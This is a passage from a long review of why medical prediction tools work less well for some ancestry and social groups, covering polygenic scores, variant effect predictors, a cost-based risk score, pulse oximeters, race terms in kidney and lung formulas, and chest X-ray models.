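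The score for diastolic blood pressure was 1.15 times as accurate in women as in men. For BMI, it was 1.4 times as accurate in the youngest quarter of participants as in the oldest. For years of schooling, it was twice as accurate in the most deprived quarter as in the least deprived, a gap about as large as the one between Europeans and East Asians in the group comparisons. The gaps also depended on who was in the training sample. A blood pressure score trained only on women was 1.35 times as accurate in women as in men, while one trained only on men was about equally accurate in both sexes.

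Mostafavi and colleagues chose the three traits because earlier work suggested that such differences existed, so the results don't show how common they are. In the schooling comparison, sorting people by adult deprivation also partly sorts them by the outcome being predicted, because education affects how well off people are as adults. But the results establish that a large gap in accuracy can arise with almost no difference in ancestry.

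Greater non-genetic variation in some subgroups does not seem to explain why the scores worked less well there. If it did, genetics would account for the smallest share of the variation where the trait varies most, but Mostafavi and colleagues found that the share was the same or higher there. The same variants seemed to matter in every subgroup, but their effects were larger in the subgroups where the scores worked better.

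Mostafavi and colleagues also found that scores for some traits pick up more than the direct effects of a person's own genes. For example, a variant that makes parents more likely to read to their children can appear to raise the children's schooling directly, even though the reading can also help children who don't inherit the variant. Comparing siblings removes much of this effect, because they share parents and differ genetically by chance. The researchers took the same variants for each of 20 traits and estimated their effects twice, once from about 19,000 pairs of siblings and once from enough unrelated people to give equal precision. For most traits, including BMI and blood pressure, the two resulting scores were about equally accurate. For height, schooling, household income and smoking, the sibling-based score was clearly worse. Part of the accuracy of the score based on unrelated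 people must therefore come from family influences, from people choosing partners who resemble them, or from leftover differences between regions and social groups, any of which could differ in another country or community.

### Ancestry and environment

Animal breeders can test whether two strains differ genetically by raising both in the same conditions. Kleman and colleagues point out that nobody can do this with people, whose living conditions differ with their ancestry. The single-cohort design of Privé and colleagues removes differences between countries and measuring procedures, but not differences in income, neighbourhood or treatment by doctors between British people of Nigerian and Polish ancestry. Mostafavi and colleagues warn against attributing gaps between ancestry groups mainly to genetics when the groups also differ greatly in social position.

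The environment could make a score less accurate by changing the variants' effects. *Fine-scale population structure and widespread conservation of genetic effect sizes* (2025) tested this in UK Biobank by comparing how well existing scores worked in stretches of DNA inherited from African and from European ancestors. For 47 of 53 measured traits, the estimated effects in participants of African and European ancestry were nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.98. So variants probably have similar effects in the two groups for most of these traits, at least in the UK. But the test doesn't show how much the non-genetic part of a trait varies in each group, or whether the original effect estimates partly reflected the environment of the Europeans who supplied the data.

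There is some evidence of such absorption for BMI. Alemu and colleagues compared ordinary scores with scores built from family data, both trained on Europeans. In people of African ancestry, the ordinary BMI score kept 5% of its European accuracy and the family-based score kept 34%. The family-based scores were generally less accurate, because family studies are small. Among 24 traits, BMI in this group was the only clear improvement after correction for multiple tests. The improvement was surprising because sibling data had made little difference to BMI prediction within the white British sample. If the result holds up, it could help explain why Lu and colleagues' BMI score did so badly in people of African ancestry, although their score also used African data.

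Martin and colleagues came closer to an experiment by changing the training data. They ran association studies of identical size in UK Biobank and BioBank Japan for 17 measured traits and five diseases. British data gave better predictions for British people, and Japanese data gave better predictions for Japanese people. Since the samples were the same size, the origin of the data clearly matters. But the Japanese training and test groups shared far more than ancestry. Both came from the same country and the same project, which recruited hospital patients, whereas UK Biobank recruited volunteers who were healthier than average. Both sets of scores predicted poorly for a third test group, UK Biobank participants of African descent, who lived in the same country as the British training sample and had joined the same project. For them, sharing a country and a measuring procedure with the training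 sample was not enough to make the scores accurate, though the comparison can't show how much of the remaining gap came from their genomes and how much from their living conditions.

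## Accuracy tests of tools that interpret rare genetic variants

Unlike most traits that polygenic scores predict, some inherited diseases are caused mainly by a single rare variant. A laboratory that has sequenced a patient's genes must work out which rare variant, if any, is the cause. It looks up how common each variant is in other people and runs programs that predict whether the variant is harmful. More diverse reference data can clearly prevent mistakes in the look-up. Researchers disagree about whether the programs are less accurate for some ancestry groups.

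### How laboratories classify a variant

*Evaluating variant pathogenicity prediction tools to establish African inclusive guidelines* (Zhou, Gheybi and colleagues, 2025) summarises the 28 criteria that two American professional bodies proposed in 2015 for classifying a variant. The evidence includes how common the variant is, whether relatives with the disease also carry it, what it does in laboratory experiments, and the output of prediction programs. The laboratory then puts the variant in one of five classes: pathogenic (disease-causing), likely pathogenic, likely benign, benign, or of uncertain significance. The last class is for variants whose evidence is too weak or too contradictory to support any of the other four. A doctor can neither base a diagnosis on such a variant nor dismiss it.

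A variant that many healthy people carry is unlikely to cause a disease. Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle, affects about 1 person in 500. Even if every patient had a variant that 1 person in 50 carries, only about a tenth of its carriers would have the disease. But a laboratory can make this argument only if its reference data include the population where the variant is common.

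### Misdiagnoses of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy

Manrai, Funke and colleagues (2016), in *Genetic Misdiagnoses and the Potential for Health Disparities*, traced a series of errors to reference data that lacked such a population. They examined variants listed as causes of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy in the Human Gene Mutation Database (HGMD), an expert-curated collection. Of these variants, 94 also appeared in sequence data from 4,300 white and 2,203 Black Americans. Five of the 94 accounted for about three quarters of the carriers, and all five were more common in Black Americans. The most common, in the gene *TNNT2*, occurred in 27.1% of them. Even if every Black American with the disease had this variant, fewer than 1% of its carriers would be ill.

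Manrai and colleagues then searched the records of a genetic testing laboratory in Boston. Between 2005 and 2007, the laboratory had told seven patients, all of African or unspecified ancestry, that they carried a "pathogenic" or "presumed pathogenic" variant that it later reclassified as benign. All seven had the disease or signs of it, so the error mattered most for their relatives. Relatives with the harmless variant could face years of heart checks and advice to give up some sports, while relatives without it could wrongly conclude that they were safe.

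The seven reports involved two of the five variants. The studies that first linked these two to the disease compared patients with only 85 healthy people in one case and 100 in the other. The French study, which covered the variant G278E in the gene *MYBPC3*, included mostly European patients but some with African ancestry. If its healthy comparison group was almost entirely European, a variant common in people of African descent would have seemed to occur only in patients.

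How many Black controls would have exposed the mistake? Manrai and colleagues simulated a comparison group of 200 people, 20 of them Black. G278E makes up 1.57% of the copies of its gene in Black Americans and 0.0122% in white Americans. Each person has two copies, so the chance that at least one of the 200 carries the variant is

1 − 0.9843⁴⁰ × 0.999878³⁶⁰ ≈ 0.49

which agrees with the 50% chance of correctly ruling the variant out that Manrai and colleagues report. With 200 white controls the chance would be about 5%. With 95 Black controls and nobody else, it would be 95%.

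In this case, a small amount of diverse data would have been enough. The laboratory lacked only the variant's frequency in Black Americans, which sequencing healthy volunteers would have provided. Rarer variants require larger samples. By Manrai and colleagues' figures, a sample of 66 Mexican Americans gives a 73% chance of ruling out a harmless variant as a cause of disease if it is found in 1% of gene copies, but only a 12% chance if it is found in 0.1%. Reference databases have since become far larger. *Inherited burden for disease predisposition in diverse populations* (2026) used a version of gnomAD, a public database, that contains the protein-coding DNA of 730,947 people. But new frequency data help only if someone revises the old labels, and in 2016 HGMD still listed four of the five variants as disease-causing.

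### Why uncertain variants are more common outside Europe

Dawood and colleagues (2024), in *Using multiplexed functional data to reduce variant classification inequities in underrepresented populations*, found that variants of uncertain significance were more prevalent in people of non-European ancestry across medical specialties. One cause is that researchers have studied fewer of these people's variants. Zhou and colleagues compared the genomes of 50 Black South African men and 50 men of European ancestry, all with prostate cancer. The South African men had more rare variants in total (4.47 million against 3.75 million), but ClinVar, a public database of classifications submitted by laboratories, listed only 39 of their variants as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, compared with 99 for the men of European ancestry.

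The other cause is that people of African ancestry have more rare variants to classify. Hoffing, Zeiberg and colleagues (2026), in *Ancestry-specific performance of variant effect predictors in clinical variant classification*, counted rare missense variants, which swap one amino acid in a protein for another, in 4,780 disease-related genes. UK Biobank participants of African ancestry had 161 each on average, those of European ancestry 94 and those of mixed American ancestry 90. Prediction programs gave no usable evidence either way for 34.9 variants per person in the African group and 22.3 in the mixed American group, which are similar shares of the totals (22% and 25%). Better frequency data would resolve some of the extra uncertain variants, because a variant that looks rare may be common in a population that nobody has sampled. But African populations have more genetic variation, so their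 members would still have more variants to classify if every population were equally well sampled.

Laboratories and researchers use prediction programs partly to make up for missing expert classifications. For example, in *Diverse Genomes, Shared Health*, Haas, Margolis and colleagues (2025) found a European bias among expert-classified variants in the ATLAS biobank and added variants that programs predicted to be harmful. This is a sensible fix only if the programs don't have the same bias.

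### The dispute over prediction programs

These programs, called variant effect predictors, were trained on different kinds of data. REVEL was trained on variants that experts had already labelled harmful or harmless. AlphaMissense, from Google DeepMind, was trained without such labels but with data on how often variants occur. EVE and ESM-1v were trained only on protein sequences, most of them from other species, on the principle that a change that rarely persists through evolution is probably harmful.

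Programs that use clinical labels or variant frequencies could become biased by ancestry. Laboratories often label a variant harmless because it is common in a reference database. If a database includes few people from some population, many of that population's harmless variants will lack that label, and a program may score similar variants as possibly harmful.

Pathak, Bora and colleagues (2024) tested for this across 14 ancestry groups in *Pervasive ancestry bias in variant effect predictors*. A 2026 review, *From conservation scores to language models*, reports that they found programs trained on clinical labels predicted harm too often in non-European populations, while programs that use no human population data performed well. In *Proteome-wide model for human disease genetics*, Orenbuch, Shearer and colleagues (2025) cite an independent analysis, probably Pathak and Bora's, that found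 significant bias towards Europeans in REVEL, AlphaMissense and BayesDel.

Hoffing and colleagues describe Pathak and colleagues' result as a difference in the distribution of scores. Because the variants themselves differ between groups, scores could differ even if a program made no errors or was equally accurate for everyone. Suppose a program wrongly flags 3% of harmless variants. Someone with 160 harmless variants will get about five false alarms, and someone with 94 about three. Hoffing and colleagues' counts are consistent with this explanation. The programs found strong evidence of harm for 1.6 to 1.8 variants per person in every ancestry group. The number with only weak evidence of harm varied more, from 4.2 to 5.7, and false alarms are most frequent among these variants.

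Hoffing and colleagues took variants that ClinVar or HGMD labelled harmful or harmless and assigned each one to every ancestry group in which gnomAD had recorded it. They then used the AUC to measure how well REVEL, AlphaMissense and a program called MutPred2 separated harmful from harmless variants in each group. When they pooled all the variants, nearly all of the 15 comparisons between Europeans and another group showed a significant difference in AUC, but when they compared only variants of similar frequency, 5 of 42 did.

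An invented example shows how this can happen, using the percentage of correct predictions for simplicity.

| | Very rare variants | Less rare variants | All variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| European group | 810 of 900 correct (90%) | 70 of 100 correct (70%) | 880 of 1,000 correct (88%) |
| Other group | 184 of 200 correct (92%) | 576 of 800 correct (72%) | 760 of 1,000 correct (76%) |

The program does slightly better for the other group in both frequency bands but 12 points worse overall, because most of that group's variants are in the band where the program does badly for both groups. This is Simpson's paradox. In the real data, the differences mostly shrank rather than reversed, but the cause was similar. The programs were much more accurate for very rare variants, and the European sample contained more of these because gnomAD includes far more Europeans. A database that covers one person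 in a thousand will miss most variants that only a few families carry.

### How far the frequency comparison can be trusted

Hoffing and colleagues conclude that laboratories can use these programs regardless of a patient's ancestry. They acknowledge that gnomAD's less accurate frequencies for non-European groups weaken their method. The largest ancestry group in gnomAD is more than a hundred times the size of the smallest.

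This error could hide a real gap. Suppose a database holds a million copies of a gene from Europeans and 5,000 from a smaller group, and a variant makes up 1 in 20,000 copies in both populations. The European data will contain about 50 copies of the variant, enough to estimate its frequency well. The smaller sample will probably contain none, so the variant will be left out of that group's test. If it does appear, its estimated frequency will be at least 1 in 5,000, or at least four times too high, and it may be grouped with more common variants. Since the programs do best on very rare variants, these misplaced variants would make the programs look more accurate for the smaller group than they are.

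The test also left out every variant that gnomAD had not recorded in anyone. Patients from poorly sampled populations are especially likely to have such variants, so the results are least informative about the patients for whom bias is the greatest concern. The five remaining differences are small, but they are more than chance would normally produce, because Hoffing and colleagues had already corrected for the number of comparisons. A non-significant result in a small group may just mean that the group had too few labelled variants to reveal a difference.

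The ClinVar labels are a further problem for both sides because, as the 2026 review points out, experts may have used some of these programs to classify the variants. A program's earlier mistakes would then be counted as correct answers when it was tested. Dawood and colleagues recommend large-scale laboratory experiments that measure the effects of many variants at once, partly because the results would be fairer training data. The results would also be better test data, since the measured effect of a variant on a protein doesn't depend on how many Europeans a database contains. Pathak and colleagues' result and Hoffing and colleagues' could both be right if the programs give more false alarms to people with more rare variants but are nearly as accurate for each variant of a given frequency.

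### African and European variants in 54 programs

Zhou and colleagues tested 54 programs on the rare variants of the 50 South African and 50 European men. They checked the predictions against ClinVar's labels and, separately, against labels from InterVar, which automatically applies 18 of the 28 classification criteria. Sensitivity is the share of harmful variants that a program flags. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) also takes false alarms into account, and is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for guessing.

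| Labels | Harmful variants, African / European | Mean sensitivity, African / European | Mean MCC, African / European |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClinVar | 39 / 99 | 0.77 / 0.74 | 0.13 / 0.14 |
| InterVar | 135 / 146 | 0.66 / 0.71 | 0.23 / 0.20 |
| Merged | 158 / 202 | 0.68 / 0.70 | 0.19 / 0.17 |

Zhou and colleagues emphasise the InterVar result, in which the programs missed more of the African men's harmful variants, but the gap reverses with ClinVar's labels. For a single program, a five-point gap on about 140 variants per group could be due to chance. Averaging over 54 programs reduces that uncertainty less than it seems to, because they all scored the same variants. The MCC isn't a reliable way to compare the groups either, because it rises with the share of harmful variants in the test set even if the error rates stay the same. In all three rows, the group with the larger share has the higher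 MCC.

Individual programs differed more, but not as Pathak and colleagues' explanation would predict. On the InterVar labels, MutationAssessor flagged 69% of the harmful African variants and 87% of the European ones, and PROVEAN flagged 62% and 80%, although Zhou and colleagues class both as programs that compare related protein sequences. MetaSVM, which learns from labelled variants, flagged 95% and 89%, and wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless African variants and 5% of the European ones. Some such gaps will arise by chance among 54 programs, but a laboratory still can't assume that a program is fair just because its developers avoided clinical labels.

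### A program designed to limit ancestry bias

Orenbuch and colleagues built the program popEVE to compare the harmfulness of variants in different genes. It starts from the scores of EVE and ESM-1v, then uses human data to adjust for how much variation people tolerate in each gene. To limit bias, the adjustment depends only on whether anyone in the database has a variant, not on how many people do.

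The adjustment still depends on who is in the database, because a harmless variant from an unsampled population counts as unseen. But it mainly shifts the scores of whole genes and barely changes the order of variants within a gene, so one missing variant should matter little. Orenbuch and colleagues found that rare variants had similar popEVE scores across gnomAD's ancestry groups. The Broad Institute's *New AI model could speed rare disease diagnosis* makes the stronger claim that the model did not perform worse in people from underrepresented backgrounds. Similar scores don't establish that, because they can still contain more errors in one group than in another. Only a comparison with reliable labels in each group would reveal those errors.

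All these tests also treat a variant's effect as the same in everyone who carries it. *Genetic background shapes AI-predicted variant effects* (2026) questions this assumption. Programs usually score a variant by inserting it into one standard reference genome. The researchers instead inserted clinical variants into thousands of DNA sequences from people around the world. The predicted effect often changed, and for many variants the prediction from the reference genome was unrepresentative. These are predictions, not measured effects on health. If they are right, developers would have to score each variant in the patient's own sequence, even with more accurate frequencies or labels.

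## Audits of risk scores, clinical formulas and measuring devices in use

Hospitals use risk scores, formulas and sensors to decide who gets extra nursing, oxygen or a place on a transplant list. Researchers who audited these tools found large gaps between Black and white patients. In the best-documented case, a shortage of data on Black patients did not cause the gap.

### A risk score trained on the cost of care

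Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial risk scores to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited one of the most widely used scores. Outside researchers rarely see more than a commercial model's output, but this team also had the model's inputs, the outcome it was trained to predict, and the patients' later health records.

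The sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The model used the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

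Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. At a given score, blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients.

The model's label was the total cost of a patient's care in the following year, and it predicted cost well for both Black and white patients. In the top 5% of predicted risk, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But the hospital and insurers spent an average of $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes care harder to reach even for insured people, and that distrust and doctors' biases also reduce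 its use. Because of the spending gap, a model that predicts cost accurately will rank many Black patients below white patients who are just as ill, a problem known as label bias.

More Black patients in the training data would not have helped. Suppose that equally ill patients cost $10,000 a year if they are white and $8,200 if they are Black. A model trained on only a few hundred Black patients might estimate the $8,200 badly. A hundred times as many would make that estimate more precise, but the model would still rank Black patients below equally ill white patients. The actual sample was also 12% Black, close to the Black share of the US population.

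To test the choice of label directly, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on a random two thirds of the data, changing only the outcome each one predicted. They then examined the 3% of the remaining patients whom each model ranked highest.

| Outcome the model predicts | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
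|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

A score that predicted illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-scoring group. But it predicted cost less accurately, which matters to a health system that runs the programme partly to save money.

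In the audit's best-known result, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the cutoff from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used illnesses recorded in the year being predicted, which would not be available when making a prediction, so the 26.7% figure is a better guide to what a new label can achieve.

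Doctors did little to correct the score. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing the ones among them with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a version that kept the same patients, inputs and training process but predicted a combination of health and cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Better data on the outcome being predicted therefore helped, without adding any patients.

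A count of chronic conditions can also understate illness in people who see doctors less often, because it includes only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed. Obermeyer returned to the subject on a KFF podcast, *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (June 2026), which covered the industry's progress since the audit. The discussion emphasised that the context of the data determines how useful and fair a model is, however precisely the model analyses the data. The costs in the 2019 audit, for example, were accurate records of spending but a poor measure of need.

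### Pulse oximeters

A model can also give wrong results because its inputs are wrong. A pulse oximeter estimates oxygen saturation, the share of haemoglobin in the arteries that is carrying oxygen. It usually clips onto a finger and shines red and infrared light through the finger. Haemoglobin absorbs more infrared light and less red light when it is carrying oxygen.

Each heartbeat pushes extra arterial blood into the finger, so part of each light signal pulses. The device divides the pulsing part by the steady part, which should cancel out the effect of skin, bone and anything else that doesn't pulse. It then divides the red result by the infrared result to get a ratio, R, and converts R to a saturation using a curve that the manufacturer fitted to measurements from volunteers. A textbook approximation of the curve is

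saturation (%) ≈ 110 − 25R

Melanin, the main pigment in skin, doesn't pulse, so the division should remove its effect, but some of it remains. The device's lamps emit a range of wavelengths, and melanin absorbs some more than others, which changes the mix of light that reaches the blood. Dark skin also weakens the signal. If these effects lowered R from 0.88 to 0.72, the device would show 92% for a patient whose true saturation was 88%.

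*In medicine, how do we machine learn anything real?* (Ghassemi and Nsoesie, 2022) points out that oximeters misread oxygen levels in people with darker skin mainly when oxygen is low, which is when the reading matters most. The paper quotes researchers at a testing laboratory who, after 20 years of such work, thought manufacturers had probably calibrated most oximeters on light-skinned people and assumed that pigment made no difference.

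*Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding and colleagues, 2020) compared oximeter readings with the oxygen saturation of arterial blood samples taken within ten minutes. When the oximeter showed a reassuring 92% to 96%, arterial saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients at one Michigan hospital. In a larger set of intensive care records from many hospitals, the rates were 17.0% and 6.2%. The study used recorded race rather than measured skin colour, so it can't show how the error rises with pigment. In 2022, Fawzy and colleagues found that overestimated readings had delayed recognition that some Black and Hispanic patients with COVID-19 qualified for treatment.

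The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to accept pulse oximeter tests on as few as ten volunteers, two of them with dark skin. In January 2025 it published draft guidance that called for larger tests across a measured range of skin tones. These tests would reveal a device's errors but not correct them. If a manufacturer fits one curve to light-skinned and dark-skinned volunteers together, the device will read too low for one group and too high for the other. Correcting the error for both groups requires a device that can detect the effect of pigment or is insensitive to it.

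Suppose a hospital uses pulse oximeter readings in a model that predicts which patients will deteriorate, and the true risk is 40% for patients whose arterial oxygen saturation is below 88% and 10% for everyone else. At Sjoding and colleagues' Michigan rates, the average risk among patients with a reading of 92% to 96% would be about 11% for white patients and 13.5% for Black patients. A model trained mostly on white patients, without race as an input, would predict about 11% for both groups.

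Adding Black patients would move that single figure towards 13.5%, which would be too high for white patients. If race were also an input, the model could give each group the right average. But it still could not identify the Black patients with dangerously low oxygen unless another input, such as breathing rate or a blood test, distinguished them. Without such an input, it would give them a predicted risk of 13.5% when their true risk was 40%. If developers also used the oximeter to define the outcome, for example by training a model to predict low oxygen, the missed cases would count as healthy in both training and testing.

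### The race term in kidney formulas

Some clinical formulas use the patient's race as an input. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020) argued that such adjustments may direct more attention and resources to white patients. Since then, specialists have removed race from several formulas, so researchers can compare patients before and after the change.

The best-studied case is the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood. Laboratories calculate it from creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys work badly. The adjustment for race dates from 1999, when researchers based a formula on a study of 1,304 white and 197 Black people, according to the trade magazine For The Record. Studies in the 1990s had found higher creatinine in Black participants, which researchers attributed to greater muscle mass. HCPLive's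 *OPTN policy gave back time to waitlisted Black kidney candidates* calls this explanation a misconception and a stereotype. The formulas raised Black patients' eGFR results by about 16% to 21%, according to *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants* (Oza, 2026).

The 1999 sample included 197 Black people, or 13% of the total. That share is not unusually low, but 197 people is a small basis for a correction applied to every Black patient in the country, whatever their build.

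In the United States, patients not yet on dialysis can start to build up waiting time for a kidney when their eGFR falls to 20. If the race term raised eGFR by 16%, a Black patient would reach that point only when the unadjusted figure had fallen to 17.2. For a patient losing three points of kidney function a year, this would delay the start by about 11 months. The American Medical Association also lists delays in specialist referral, medication and dialysis as effects of the race term.

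New equations for estimating kidney function without race appeared in 2021. Two years later, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which runs the US transplant system, required hospitals to recalculate the waiting times of Black candidates. The AMA reports that in the first six months, 6,103 patients regained a median of 1.7 years of waiting time, and 491 of them received a kidney from a deceased donor.

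Those counts alone don't show that the change caused any transplants, since some of these patients would have received a kidney anyway. A comparison of transplant rates from January 2022 to June 2025 is better evidence. Mass General Brigham's *National policy associated with increased kidney transplants for Black patients* reports that more than 21,000 candidates gained waiting time, and that the policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates. The increase appeared both in patients who joined the list before starting dialysis and in those who joined after. But other things may have changed over the same period, and HCPLive reports that transplant rates are declining even though candidates regained waiting time.

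Another analysis, reported by the Colorado medical campus CU Anschutz, found that 32% of Black candidates' listings gained time in the year after the requirement, and that the candidates who gained time had a significantly higher rate of transplants from deceased donors. They were also more likely to be older, female and heavier than other Black candidates, so the two groups may have differed in other ways that affect who gets a kidney.

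The policy restored waiting time only to people already on the transplant list. These figures leave out patients whose doctors never referred them because the old formula showed adequate kidney function.

McGovern's *From Equation to Equity* (2026) reports that health systems have unevenly adopted the 2021 version of the equation, which omits race. In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations were still urging a nationwide move to race-free estimates in decisions about medication. KFF's review *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (November 2026) describes a growing number of specialties and institutions moving away from tools that use race. Many remain, however. The Markup's *Is the patient Black check this box for yes* (2025) counted 42 risk calculators, five medical devices and five laboratory results that still used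 race or ethnicity in March 2025.

### The race term in lung formulas

Lung tests are a harder problem, because the formula defines what counts as normal. A patient breathes out as hard as possible into a device, and the doctor compares the volume with what is expected for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Older formulas also used race, because Black people in population studies had lungs 10% to 15% smaller on average than white people.

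A Black patient who breathes out 3 litres, when the expected volume is 4 litres, scores 75% of normal. If a race term lowers the expected volume by 15%, to 3.4 litres, the same breath scores 88% of normal, and a doctor may see no disease. The Markup reports that this adjustment makes it harder for Black patients to join the transplant waiting list.

In *Implications of Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations* (2024), Diao and colleagues projected that removing race from the equations would raise yearly disability payments by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and lower them by about $0.5 billion for white veterans. The equations with and without race predicted symptoms, new lung disease and death about equally well.

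Shah, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations*, looked for measurements that could replace race. They fitted formulas to adults in UK Biobank with no history of smoking or lung disease, then tested them on other UK Biobank participants and on similar adults in NHANES, a US health survey. Only 1.2% of the UK Biobank group was Black. The average error across racial groups was 0.60 litres for a formula that gave extra weight to smaller groups and 0.59 litres for one that did not, so rebalancing the data did not make up for the missing information.

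Body measurements helped more, because people of the same height can have longer or shorter trunks, and a longer trunk leaves more room for the lungs. The table shows the average error for Black adults as the researchers added measurements, and how much further adding race would have reduced it.

| Body measurements in the formula | Error, UK Biobank | Further cut from adding race | Error, NHANES | Further cut from adding race |
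|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 0.75 litres | 47.4% | 0.62 litres | 29.5% |
| Height and sitting height | 0.68 litres | 42.6% | 0.55 litres | 20.5% |
| Height, sitting height and waist | 0.65 litres | 40.3% | 0.47 litres | 0.9% |

Adding two tape measurements made race almost redundant in the US survey, but most of race's contribution remained in the British data. Shah and colleagues suggest that childhood conditions, lifetime exposure to pollution and genetic differences may explain some of the rest, none of which a single adult measurement captures well.

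The formulas that included race also transferred poorly to other populations. UK Biobank had no Hispanic category, so these formulas treated Hispanic adults in NHANES as "Other". When height was the only body measurement, their errors for Hispanic adults were 22.1% larger than those of the formulas without race. For Asian adults, including race cut the error by almost half in the British data but slightly increased it in the American data. Results for Hispanic and Asian adults are scarce because most of this research concerns Black patients. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, makes the same observation about evidence on biased medical AI.

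A smaller error isn't enough to decide whether a formula should include race. Each formula in the study predicts the lung volume of people who seem healthy. If poor housing or polluted air has reduced the lung volume of many Black adults without causing obvious disease, the more accurate formula will treat the damage as normal. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend testing formulas against symptoms, hospital admissions and deaths.

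### When a race term improves predictions

Removing race can also make a model worse for Black patients. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) examines predictions of colorectal cancer, which use patients' reports of whether a close relative has had the disease. This family history is less informative if patients don't know it or doctors record it badly.

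The data came from 77,836 adults in the south-eastern United States, 69% of them Black. Black participants were less likely than white participants to report a family history of the cancer being studied (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely not to know, although a slightly larger share of them developed it within ten years. A reported family history multiplied the odds of developing the cancer by 1.74 among white participants but made no detectable difference among Black participants (odds ratio 0.98).

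Zink and colleagues compared a model without race with one that included race and let family history count differently for Black and white participants. The first model underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for white participants, while the second was better calibrated for both. Black participants made up 66.1% of the half with the highest predicted risk under the first model and 74.4% under the second, a change that could give more Black patients access to screening. The AUC for Black participants rose only from 0.608 to 0.611, so the second model mainly improved calibration rather than the ranking of patients within the group.

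Missing family histories can explain only part of this. In the second model, Black participants without a reported family history had 1.38 times the odds of cancer of similar white participants. If 6% of them had an unrecorded affected relative, and this raised their risk by 80%, as it did for white participants, the group's average risk would rise by only about 5%, not 38%. Even with some records missing, Black participants who reported an affected relative would be expected to have clearly higher risk than those who didn't, but they did not. Mistaken reports could further weaken the link between reported family history and cancer. Zink and colleagues also expect that differences in screening, access to care and environment contribute to the higher baseline risk. Including race improved the predictions, but the results don't show that it did so mainly by correcting for poor records.

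These results show that a group can supply most of the data and still get worse predictions. Black participants outnumbered white participants by more than two to one, yet the model without race still understated their risk. Recruiting more Black participants with the same incomplete family histories would have made predictions worse for white participants without making Black participants' histories more informative.

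The Council of Medical Specialty Societies (2023) concluded that including race can help, harm or make no difference, depending on the formula. Much depends on whether the outcome being predicted means the same thing in each group. Zink and colleagues predicted diagnosed cancer, checked partly against cancer registries, and their results held under other definitions of the outcome. Race could therefore correct for inputs that were less informative for Black participants. The care-management score's fault was that it predicted cost instead of illness. Adding race would probably have changed little, because the score already predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients.

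## Audits of medical imaging systems and language models

Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the care-management score's fault to its label because they had other records of the patients' health. Auditors of image models often have only the label, so they can easily find a gap but struggle to explain it. A 2026 review, *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, found that unrepresentative data made up 38% of the sources of bias reported in studies of diagnostic AI, and faulty labels 19%. These percentages reflect how often researchers named each source and don't measure how much of any gap it caused.

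### Missed disease in chest X-rays

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained neural networks on three public collections: 371,858 images from a Boston hospital (MIMIC-CXR), 223,648 from Stanford (CheXpert) and 112,120 from the US National Institutes of Health. They also trained one network on all three combined. The networks received only the images as input. Their output labels included "no finding", meaning that none of the listed diseases is present. The audit's main measure was the underdiagnosis rate, the share of patients with a disease whom the model labels "no finding".

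Only the Boston collection included race and insurance type. There, the model wrongly classed ill patients as healthy more often if they were Black, Hispanic, female, under 20 or insured through Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. This error was often more common still among patients who belonged to two of these groups. The model wrongly flagged healthy people as ill less often in the same groups. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues conclude that the model leaned towards calling these patients healthy, rather than simply making more random errors.

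A shortage of data doesn't obviously explain this. 48% of the Boston images were of women, and the smallest combined groups did not consistently have the highest rates.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning*, objected that differences between the patient groups can produce the same pattern. The audit used one cut-off for everyone, but the groups differed in age and in the proportion of people who were ill. In the Stanford data, 21% of Black women under 40 had no finding, compared with 7% of white women over 40.

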